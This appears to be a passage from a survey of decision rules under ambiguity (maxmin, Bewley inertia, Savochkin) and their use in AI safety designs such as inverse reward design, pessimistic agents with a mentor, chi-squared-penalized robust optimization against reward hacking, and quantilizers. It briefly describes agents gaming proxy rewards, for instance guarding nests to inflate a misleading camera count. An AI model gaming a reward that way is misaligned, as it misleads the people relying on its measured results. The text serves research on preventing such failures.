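No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that P(red) is greater than P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) must be greater than P(red). People's attitudes to money can't explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

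The two choices together violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility. Under this principle, a choice between two bets should not depend on the cases where both pay the same. The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added to each if the ball is yellow, so anyone who prefers red should also prefer "red or yellow". Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people break the principle deliberately and don't want to change their choices after thinking them over.

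The worst-case rule reproduces the choices most people make in Ellsberg's urn problem, where a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If an agent allows every possible proportion of black to yellow, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore picks red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

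### From axioms to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, worked out exactly which preferences amount to following this rule. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and an *act* *f* produces an outcome *f*(*s*) in each state *s*. The rule gives an act the value

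V(*f*) = min Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *u* is the agent's utility function, the sum runs over the states, and the minimum is over all priors *P* in a set *C*.

Most of their axioms are standard. They require that the agent can rank all acts consistently, that its ranking has no sudden jumps, and that it never prefers an act that is worse in every state. The two distinctive axioms concern mixtures, in which a random device such as a coin decides which of two acts applies.

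*Uncertainty aversion* means that an agent that is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow look equally good, but each might have no chance of winning. Tossing a coin to choose between them removes the ambiguity, because the agent then wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Ellsberg had already noticed that people who are free to pick a colour could do this.

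*Certainty-independence* means that mixing two acts with the same sure thing never reverses the agent's preference between them. Ordinary expected utility relies on a stronger axiom, which extends this to mixing with any third act. The urn shows why someone might reject the stronger axiom. An agent may be indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow. When each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the yellow bet stays the same but the black bet becomes the coin toss, which the agent now has a reason to prefer. Mixing with a sure payment creates no such reason, because a sure payment doesn't hedge against anything.

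These axioms lead to a set of priors and a minimum, as can be shown by valuing each act at the sure amount of utility that the agent finds equally good. This value is a function of the act's utilities in the different states. By certainty-independence, doubling all of those utilities doubles the value, and adding 5 to all of them adds 5. By uncertainty aversion, the average of two acts is worth at least the average of their values, so the function's graph is shaped like a dome. At any point on the dome, a flat sheet can touch it without going below it anywhere. Each sheet represents a weighted average of the utilities. The other axioms ensure that the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The dome's height at any point is the height of the lowest sheet there, so an act's value is its lowest expected utility over all these distributions. With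 the stronger independence axiom, the dome would be flat, so one sheet would cover it and the set would contain a single prior.

The theorem shows that an agent with these preferences behaves as if it had some set of probabilities, but it doesn't specify which set the agent should use. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, point out that this set need not match any range of probabilities that the evidence supports.

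### Keeping the status quo unless every prior favours change

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. If the ranking depends on the prior, the agent has no preference. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia to settle these cases. One option is the status quo, and the agent leaves it only for an option it prefers.

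Someone who holds a bet on red in Ellsberg's urn would therefore refuse to swap it for a bet on black, since black might have no chance, but if they held the bet on black they would also refuse to swap it for red, since black might have a chance of 2/3. A maxmin agent would choose red whichever bet it held. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports evidence of such incomplete preferences.

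Under Bewley's rule, an agent abstains by keeping to its current course unless it has sufficient reason to change, so the rule doesn't need the penalty for abstaining that Chow's does. Similarly, El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier abstains when its surviving hypotheses disagree.

The two rules are closely related. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. They model objective rationality by unanimity among the priors. Unanimity leaves many pairs of options unranked, but the agent may still have to choose between them. Suppose it then takes a certain option over an uncertain one unless every prior rates the uncertain one at least as highly. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given a few basic conditions, the result is exactly the maxmin rule with the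 same set of priors. This is perhaps the best argument for maxmin for cautious agents, though they acknowledge that always defaulting to certainty is a demanding requirement.

The rules come apart when the status quo is itself risky. In the flood, suppose the manager can say only that the probability of hybrids counting as native is between 0.3 and 0.8:

| Action | Value if hybrids count as native | Value if they do not | Lowest expected value |
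|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the nests | 10 | −20 | −11 |
| Trap the birds | −20 | 10 | −14 |
| Leave them alone | −15 | 0 | −12 |

A maxmin manager that must pick one of these actions guards the nests. A manager that follows Bewley's rule leaves the birds to the flood, because at a probability of 0.3 leaving them is worth −4.5 and guarding them is worth −11. Inertia protects against harmful intervention but not against harm from inaction.

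Other economists have proposed less extreme rules. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) proposed *variational preferences*, which still take a minimum over priors but add a penalty that keeps implausible priors from dominating. Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, uses the set of priors only to rule out options. His agent has a safe default and a best-guess prior. It discards any option that, under some prior *q* in the set, would achieve less than a fraction *k*(*q*) of the default's expected utility. It then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility under its best-guess prior.

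Savochkin's rule requires utilities of zero or more, so this version of the original reserve example, without the flood, adds 20 to every value. Guarding is then worth 30 if hybrids count as native and 0 if they don't, while leaving the birds alone is worth 20 either way. If the probability that hybrids count as native lies between 0.6 and 0.9, with a best guess of 0.8, a maxmin manager leaves the birds alone, because guarding might be worth only 18. Under Savochkin's rule with *k* set at 0.85, guarding passes the filter, since 18 is more than 85% of 20. Guarding is worth 24 on the best guess, so a manager following this rule guards the nests.

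### Treating readings as states of the world

These results all concern doubt about what the world is like. But the manager may know everything about the birds and still be unsure what its goal requires. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, represented by many priors and one utility function, from indecisiveness in tastes, represented by one prior and many utility functions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers only indecisiveness in beliefs.

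Designers can still apply it to goals by treating each reading as a state. In one state "native" means unmixed, and in another it means descended from the birds that were here. The agent doesn't know which state it is in. This approach is natural and is already used in the tables for the reserve, but it requires several assumptions.

The value of $100 doesn't depend on which ball is drawn from the urn, but a surviving hybrid brood is worth 10 on one reading of the goal and −20 on the other. An outcome therefore has to include the reading, as in "the hybrids survive and they count as native". The theorem assumes that the agent can rank all such outcomes when nothing is uncertain. The agent must know, for instance, whether guarding hybrids when they don't count is worse than losing them to a flood when they do. Gilboa and colleagues state this as a separate axiom, which ensures that gaps in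 the agent's preferences come only from its beliefs. For an agent with a doubtful goal, that axiom assumes away much of the difficulty.

Maxmin compares levels of value across readings, so the readings must share a zero point as well as the unit that the expected-value calculation needed. In the reserve without the flood, leaving the birds alone is worth 0. If we add 25 to every value in the column for "they do not count", that reading still ranks the three actions in the same order, with the same gaps between them. The expected values all rise by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But if the manager allows every probability from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value of guarding rises from −20 to 5, while that of leaving the birds alone stays at 0. The maxmin choice therefore switches from leaving the birds alone to guarding them.

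| Rule | Needs a common unit | Needs a common zero |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | No |
| Maxmin | Yes | Yes |
| Bewley's rule with a limited set of priors | Yes | No |
| Bewley's rule with every prior allowed | No | No |

Bewley's rule compares two options under one prior at a time, so a constant added to every option's value on one reading cancels out. If the rule allows every prior, it requires only that the new option be better on each reading, so the units don't matter either. Maxmin cannot avoid needing a shared zero, because its certainty-independence axiom refers to acts that are equally good in every state, and no one can identify an action that is equally good on every reading without a shared zero.

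One way to set the zero is to value the fallback at 0 on every reading. Maxmin then picks an action over the fallback only if no prior rates it lower, which is almost exactly Bewley's rule with the fallback as the status quo. This changes the decision in the flood case. Compared with leaving the birds alone, guarding gains 25 if hybrids count and loses 20 if they don't. With a probability of 0.3 that they count, its expected value is −6.5, so the manager lets the flood destroy the nests. Savage suggested a different zero, the best available option in each state, which leads to minimizing the greatest possible *regret*. But Savochkin notes that most models of regret allow circular preferences. The goal doesn't include either zero, so the designers have to make another value judgement to choose one.

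Treating readings as states also assumes that one of them is correct. If every reading leaves out the vase, maxmin protects it no better than a rule that requires all the readings to agree. Some theoretical work supports the idea that ambiguity aversion compensates for an incomplete list. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1994) and Mukerji (1997) showed that, for a related class of models, ambiguity can arise because the agent's description of the world leaves out relevant states. But caution about the listed cases helps with an unlisted one only if the same actions are risky in both.

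When the concept is unsettled, no reading of it is the true one, and choosing by the minimum becomes a compromise between readings, like one among people who disagree. It selects the action whose lowest value under any reading is highest. This may be a reasonable way to treat hybrids while "native" has no settled meaning. But it relies on a principle of fairness between readings, which an argument about hedging against an unknown fact doesn't establish.

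### When the choice comes in stages

Maxmin causes problems when an agent makes more than one decision. In the flood example, suppose the manager tosses a coin, guarding the nests on heads and trapping the birds on tails. The expected value is −5 on both readings, which is better than the lowest value of any single action, so uncertainty aversion favours the toss. But if the coin lands tails, trapping has a lowest value of −14, and the manager would rather toss again for −5. It would also prefer to toss again after heads. If it can do so without penalty, it will keep tossing and never act.

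Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such difficulties undermine the whole approach. They count a choice as rational if the person who made it would not regret it after seeing an analysis of it. Ellsberg's choices may pass this test taken singly, they argue, but not once people see what the same preferences lead to in a sequence. With the colours changed to match Ellsberg's urn, their main example has three steps:

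1. Somebody draws a ball and hides it. The agent may pay a fee of 3 for a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow.
2. The agent learns whether the ball is yellow.
3. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black, with a prize of 10 for being right.

There are four plans, with these payoffs after the fee:

| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on black | −3 | 7 | 7 | 3.67 |
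| Pay, then bet on red | 7 | −3 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on black. If the fee were 4, paying and betting on black would be worth only 2.67, and the best plan would be to keep the money and bet on red. An agent that always carries out its best plan will therefore bet on black if it has paid the fee and on red if it hasn't. The fee can't be recovered by the time the agent bets, and the news, the remaining colours and the prize are the same in both cases, so the agent is letting a sunk cost decide its bet.

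The agent could instead recalculate when it hears that the ball isn't yellow. Updating each prior by Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the agent bets on red whether or not it has paid. The sunk cost no longer affects its choice, but it departs from its original plan. An agent that doesn't foresee this change pays the fee and ends up with a plan worth 0.33. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that in other problems such an agent can end up with less in every state than it could have had.

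An agent that foresees the change won't pay the fee, and settles for 3.33. But if it could place its bet before hearing whether the ball was yellow, it would pay the fee, bet on black and expect at least 3.67. So it would give up as much as 0.33 to avoid free information. An agent with a single prior never does this, because free information never lowers the payoff it expects.

Supporters have tried to repair the approach. Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent discard priors that would make it abandon its plan. In the example, an agent that has paid drops every prior that gives black a probability below 1/6, while one that hasn't paid keeps them all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the two agents then hold different beliefs about the same ball after receiving the same information. Epstein and Schneider restrict the theory to information that causes no reversals. Learning whether the ball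 is red causes none, for example, because the probability of red was known from the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should also cover an agent that receives other information.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, accepts these examples but denies that they show irrationality. A modeller might want three things: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and agents that carry out their plans. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so no theory that allows them can fully provide all three. Siniscalchi gives up the third. In his view, the agent avoids the news to keep its later self from abandoning the plan, not because it is averse to information. If it could bind itself to a plan, more information would never hurt, because it could always commit to ignoring it. He compares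 this to a smoker who throws away the cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison, arguing that people can revise how they think about uncertainty, whereas they can't reason away a craving.

Siniscalchi also has doubts about sunk-cost sensitivity. He describes two problems in which the agent hears the same news, and which differ only in the payoff for a ball that the news rules out. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's method, the agent keeps a range of priors in one problem and a single prior in the other. Ambiguity is supposed to reflect a lack of information, he says, and the agent has the same information in both problems.

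The two sides also disagree about Ellsberg's original choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people make these choices out of a habit that serves them well against opponents who can rig the odds, but that they wrongly apply to an urn nobody has rigged. Siniscalchi doubts that this explains results that have recurred across countries and age groups. Nehring, replying in the same journal issue, holds that a rational agent should look for choices that are robust to ambiguity rather than try to avoid ambiguity itself.

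In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, because Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The manager faces the same problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the proposed solution, but they exempt Bewley's rule from that objection.

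Committing to a plan may be easier for a machine than for a person, since designers can program the machine to follow the plan it made at the start. They would then have to accept that it is somewhat sensitive to sunk costs. A maxmin agent that recalculates at every step is more worrying, because it may have a reason to avoid asking the wardens even when asking is free.

### Choosing the set

In the reserve without the flood, suppose the probability that hybrids count as native lies between *a* and *b*. A maxmin manager guards the nests if *a* is above 2/3, traps the birds if *b* is below 1/3, and otherwise leaves them alone. The manager never intervenes if the range runs from 0 to 1. If the range narrows to a single probability, the manager maximizes expected value and has no protection if that probability is wrong.

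Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* suggests that statistical confidence regions can define the range. Suppose the wardens' archive holds 600 rulings on similar hybrids, 420 of them "native". A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.663 to 0.737, which includes values below 2/3, so the manager leaves the birds alone. A 90% interval starts at about 0.669, just above 2/3, and the manager guards the nests. The manager's action therefore depends on the chosen confidence level. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point when they compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level, which is ultimately subjective.

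Without an archive, the manager can't start with the widest possible range of probabilities and expect experience to narrow it. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two readings by some factor. If the manager's initial range includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, it still will after any number of rulings, unless they prove one reading correct.

The list of readings raises the same problem as the range of probabilities. Adding a reading can lower an action's worst case but never raise it. If the fallback is harmless, extra readings make the agent stop more often, as they also do when it acts only if all its readings agree. Otherwise, the most alarming reading can determine what the agent does. If somebody adds a reading on which leaving any bird to drown is worth −1,000, and the manager can't rule it out, the manager will rescue every bird in the reserve, including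 the introduced ones it was supposed to trap. The behavior of learned agents that plan for the worst case therefore depends heavily on how their designers or training data limit the cases they consider.

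## Worst-case planning when the reward is uncertain

Researchers have built worst-case planners that limit which cases they consider, based on the setting the reward was written for, the agent's own beliefs about the world, or a record of trusted behaviour.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the oldest of these designs, which is now mainly of historical interest. Designers check that a reward function leads to good behaviour in the conditions they have in mind, so the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants and interpret it in light of those conditions.

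In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground without lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in her tests as the reward she wrote, so the robot can infer nothing about lava from her choice.

The reward for a route is *w* · φ, where φ lists the route's features, such as how many tiles of each terrain it crosses, and *w* gives each feature a weight. Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the routes a robot would take in the training setting if it followed them. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well there. If the true weights are *w*, the probability of writing *w̃* is proportional to exp(β *w* · φ̃), where a higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives

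P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*),

where *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. Every route in the training setting crosses zero lava tiles, so the weight on lava cancels out. If the robot started with separate beliefs about each terrain, its beliefs about lava stay as wide as they were, while those about grass and dirt narrow.

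Computing *Z*(*w*) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the robot as if it had watched β expert demonstrations of the behaviour the written reward produces in training.

### Choosing a route by its worst sampled reward

Doubt about the reward does not make a robot cautious if it maximizes expected value, because that amounts to planning with the average weights. Suppose that a dirt tile is worth −1 and that the robot draws three rewards from its posterior, which value a lava tile at −8, −1 and 6:

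| Route | Lava worth −8 | Lava worth −1 | Lava worth 6 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (2 dirt tiles, 2 lava) | −18 | −4 | 10 | −4 | −18 |
| Detour (8 dirt tiles) | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that judges routes by their average reward across the samples takes the shortcut, while one that judges them by their worst reward takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each step, so that the worst sampled reward could differ from one tile to the next. This method is more conservative and was much more robust in a preliminary comparison. They suspect this is because different sampled rewards can supply the worst cases for different terrains, so no single reward has to capture all of them.

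The robot must also fix a reference point before it compares worst cases, for the same reason that maxmin needs a common zero. Suppose it measures each route against the shortcut, which in effect treats crossing lava as the normal choice and staying on dirt as a risk. The shortcut is then worth 0 on every sampled reward, and the detour is worth 10, −4 or −18. Because the detour's worst case is below 0, the robot drives across the lava.

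The researchers compared three reference points. The first values the starting position at 0, so the robot tends to stay put when the sampled rewards disagree. The second uses the average features from training, so the robot tries to reproduce familiar behaviour. The third compares each route with all the others available on the map. The training average worked best. The researchers attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

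### The lava experiment

The main experiment used grid maps on which a robot moved in four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot touched lava and compared that count with the count for a robot that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava, but the written reward gave that feature an arbitrary weight. Another version resembled CoinRun. Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava, whereas the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. In both versions, inverse reward design greatly reduced contact with lava.

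Two harder versions removed the lava feature. Each tile produced 50 noisy measurements, and the simulated designer did not account for lava. When the designer fitted a reward directly to the measurements, using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, the results resembled those of the simpler versions. When a classifier first sorted every tile into one of the three known terrains, both robots did worse. The classifier could label lava as the target, and the label did not show that the tile was unfamiliar.

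The method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that uses it to avoid lava would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key improvement. The method also requires that at least one of the rewards the robot considers be close to the true one. If the robot described each tile of terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would match what the designer wanted.

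### Blending two rewards

Armstrong has suggested a gentler alternative to maximizing the minimum reward. An AI that learned from videos of happy people might have the goal of making people happy or of making such videos. It could ask which goal its designers meant, or maximize a conservative blend of the two rewards, such as log *R*₁ + log *R*₂. Armstrong expects this blend to produce many videos, but also many happy people. In CoinRun, an agent maximizing such a blend would run to the right and pick up the coin on its way.

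The logarithm heavily penalizes neglecting either reward. Suppose that the AI has a fixed budget, that *R*₁ counts happy people and *R*₂ counts videos, and that making a person happy costs 100 times as much as making a video. An agent that maximizes *R*₁ + *R*₂ spends everything on videos. A maxmin agent spends 99% on people, which makes the two counts equal. The blended agent spends half on each, whatever the prices. It doesn't need a common unit for the two rewards, because multiplying a reward by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm.

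The sum of logarithms does need a zero point for each reward that makes every value positive, and the goal doesn't determine where to put it. In the flood, guarding the nests was worth 10 or −20 depending on the reading, and leaving the birds alone was worth −15 or 0. The sum of logarithms ranks options by the product of their values, so the ranking can change with the zero point. If we add 30 to every value, leaving the birds alone wins by 450 to 400. If we add 100, guarding the nests wins by 8,800 to 8,500.

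Blending works best when an agent can serve both goals at once, as in CoinRun. When it must divide a budget between them, a large share goes to the wrong one. When the goals are opposed, such as guarding a bird and trapping it, blending them may not be useful. The AI also has to come up with the right reward as a candidate, and Armstrong would count even that as a good success. The trained CoinRun agent had no second reward to blend with its first.

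### Pessimism about how the world works

The robot on the lava maps is uncertain only about its reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is also uncertain about how its world works. It has a large set of *world models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

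Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. With β = 0.8, the agent plans for the worse of the first two, and with β = 0.9, for the worst of the first three. An unlikely model affects the agent's plans only if β is high enough to include it. β serves the same purpose as the confidence level did when the manager had an archive of rulings.

The agent also has a mentor, and it decides when to hand over in four steps:

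1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
3. It compares the result with its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount.
4. If the mentor's value is higher, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

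Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent handing over to the mentor tends to zero, and that its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For a given event, consider a world model that matches the true world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Let *p* be the probability the agent initially assigned to this model. Then the probability that one of the agent's own actions ever causes the event to happen for the first time is at most (1 − β)/*p*.

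The proof relies on the same ambiguity that causes goal misgeneralization. Until the event happens, the doom model and the true model make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift the odds between them. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set the agent considers, and any action that triggers the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore prefers another action if one has a positive value, and otherwise hands over to the mentor.

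If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, the agent is unlikely to cause it either, even if the designers never described or thought of it. But this requires the agent to be extremely cautious. If *p* is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The required β also varies from event to event, because the agent may give a more complicated doom model a lower initial probability. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, since the agent would begin acting with much more confidence in the true model.

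The agent can choose good actions more often than its mentor does. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other ½. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the mentor has taken both actions. But if some program of limited complexity can identify the actions the mentor would never take, then the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as β does.

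The theorem guards against unprecedented events, which are only roughly the same as harmful ones. It discourages beneficial new events as much as harmful ones, and it gives no protection against repeating a harm that has already happened. If a warden once shot a hybrid by mistake, for example, shooting hybrids is no longer unprecedented. The agent also still maximizes the reward it receives, so if wardens had guarded hybrid nests before, it could keep guarding them to raise a misleading camera count. And the rule assumes that the mentor is always available, so it doesn't help when a flood arrives while the wardens are away.

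The theory also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. The general form of the agent requires far too much computation to run, and the results about its performance don't establish how long it takes to catch up with the mentor.

### How the worst case turns into a penalty

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a version of worst-case planning that existing training methods can approximate. The agent has a proxy reward and a *reference policy*, which is a way of behaving that is trusted but could be improved. It doesn't know the true reward, but it assumes that the proxy has a correlation of *r* with it across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Many reward functions meet this condition. The agent judges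 each policy by the one that gives it the lowest reward, and chooses the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The minimum over all these rewards has an exact formula. To derive it, let *S* be the proxy score and *T* the true reward, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy.

1. Split the true reward into *T* = *r* · *S* + √(1 − *r*²) · *U*. Here *U* is whatever the proxy misses. Under the reference policy it averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and has no correlation with *S*. Nothing else about it is known.
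2. Let *L* be the number of times more often the agent reaches a given situation and action than the reference policy does. An agent that copies the reference policy has *L* = 1 everywhere. The agent's true reward is the average of *L* · *T* under the reference policy.
3. If the agent's average proxy score is *S̄*, the first part of *T* contributes *r* · *S̄*. The contribution of *U* depends on where *U* is low. In the worst case, it is lowest where the agent goes unusually often for reasons that the proxy score doesn't account for.
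4. The possible versions of *U* form a sphere in a space with many dimensions, and the agent's reward is a linear function on it. Such a function has a single lowest point, directly opposite its highest.

The worst-case reward is therefore

*r* · *S̄* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *S̄*²),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of *L*² under the reference policy minus 1. It is 0 for an agent that copies the reference policy and grows as the agent departs from it. The search for the worst reward has turned into the proxy score minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour.

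Suppose wardens use four conservation measures equally often. Two of them score 1 on the proxy, two score −1, and *r* is 0.6. A manager that divides its time equally between the two high-scoring measures has *S̄* = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty is zero and the true reward is certain to be 0.6. A manager that uses only one of them has the same proxy score, but χ² is 3 and its worst case is about −0.53, which is worse than copying the wardens. The correlation guarantees that the two measures are good on average, but one of them may be harmful. The first manager behaves like a quantilizer that samples from the top half of what the wardens do.

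Occupancy-regularized policy optimization (described in a later section) is an earlier method that also subtracts a penalty based on χ². It doesn't deduct *S̄*², so it would penalize even the first manager. The penalty in Liu and colleagues' formula grows much faster as trust in the proxy declines. Relative to the proxy score, its weight rises from about 0.5 when *r* is 0.9 to about 10 when *r* is 0.1, while the earlier method's weight never exceeds 1.

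### Situations the reference policy never reaches

The correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations that never occur under the reference policy. The worst case in those situations is unboundedly bad, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would never enter them. The guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the formula indicates applies only if it avoids those situations.

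In practice, a neural network has to estimate *L* by learning to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of the earlier method trained this network too little, so its agents still behaved in ways the reference policy did not. In a traffic simulation, the network classified about 4 in 10,000 of the earlier agent's visits as situations and actions absent from the reference behaviour. Training the network more halved that share, and the worst-case agent made no such visits. In simulations of a pandemic and of blood-glucose control, the network detected no such visits by any agent, but it may simply have failed to recognize rare events.

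This is a serious weakness for an agent facing a new kind of situation. The rule is strictest where its estimate of familiarity is least reliable. It also assumes that the reference record comes from the agent's current conditions.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their agent in five environments whose proxies have known flaws. The traffic proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes, for instance, and the pandemic proxy leaves out political costs. In the language-model task, a small model supplies the proxy and a much larger one the true reward. In this table, the reference policy scores 0 throughout:

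| Environment | True reward, earlier method | True reward, worst-case agent | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case agent had a better worst-case result than the earlier method in all five environments, but it earned less true reward in three of them. Its clearest success was in the pandemic simulation, where it did better than the reference policy and the earlier method did worse.

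The worst-case figures leave out situations that the reference policy never reached, which are the ones where the reward could be lowest. The figures are also all negative, while an agent that copied the reference policy would score 0. The trained agents were therefore some way from the best policy for their own objective, and the theorem did not guarantee that they would improve on the reference policy, although all five did.

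A variant narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It earned 16.5 in traffic and 3.7 in the pandemic. Its worst case was positive in both (0.20 and 0.65) when tested against rewards built from the features it knew. The worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues rebuilt the rewards from the true reward's features, some of which the agent had never seen. Narrowing the set makes an agent less cautious, but protects it only if the list of features is complete.

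Results depend heavily on *r*, and there is no established way to choose it. The researchers trained agents with different values of *r* and kept the agent with the best worst case. The selected values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. In the tomato environment, on its original scale, the reference policy earns about 6. The worst-case agent earned 8.2 with *r* = 0.4, but only 0.1 with *r* = 0.1 and 0.4 with *r* = 0.9. The failure at 0.9 is what one would expect from trusting a flawed proxy too much. The failure at 0.1 is more surprising because such a heavy penalty should have kept the agent close to the reference policy. It suggests that training did not find the policy that scores best under the formula.

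One suggestion is to have people supply the true reward for a sample of situations and use the low end of a confidence interval for *r*. With 100 independent cases and an observed correlation of 0.5, a 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. But those cases would come from familiar conditions, so they can't show whether the proxy still works elsewhere.

### When guarding against the worst means staying close to the familiar

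Under these assumptions, planning for the worst reward and limiting departure from familiar behaviour are nearly the same calculation. Designers can therefore examine a penalty they might otherwise choose by trial and error. For example, giving the proxy score and the penalty equal weight in Liu and colleagues' formula amounts to assuming that *r* is about 0.71, and a designer can consider whether to trust the proxy that much.

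Other sets of possible rewards lead to other penalties. Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that planning with some common penalties, including one that favours more random behaviour, is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can change the reward in each situation separately. Their own adversary has less freedom, because a single correlation limits its changes across all situations together.

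The equivalence holds because the reference policy is the agent's only source of information about how far to trust the proxy. An agent that knows more can guard against the worst case and still do something new. Suppose moving the hybrids to an enclosure is the best option on both readings of "native", but no warden has ever done it. A manager will move the birds if it only has to guard against the worse of those two readings. If it has to guard against every reward correlated with its proxy, it never will, because nothing limits how bad an unfamiliar action might be. If the wardens have always left nests alone, the same penalty will make the manager leave them alone too, even as the water rises.

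## The case for optimizing less

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour restrains an agent even if it never notices that its goal has failed. *Mild optimization* is any design that deliberately stops short of finding the highest-scoring option. Its advocates expect a proxy to be badly wrong about some actions and a less thorough search to be less likely to find them. Marklund and colleagues' proof that a restrained agent can benefit from even a poor proxy supports this idea but doesn't establish what kind of restraint to use.

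### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known design, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 workshop paper. It uses a proxy and a *base distribution*, which is a trusted pattern of behaviour, such as the actions people take in the same job and how often they take each one. The quantilizer ranks actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. When *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximizer limited to actions people sometimes take.

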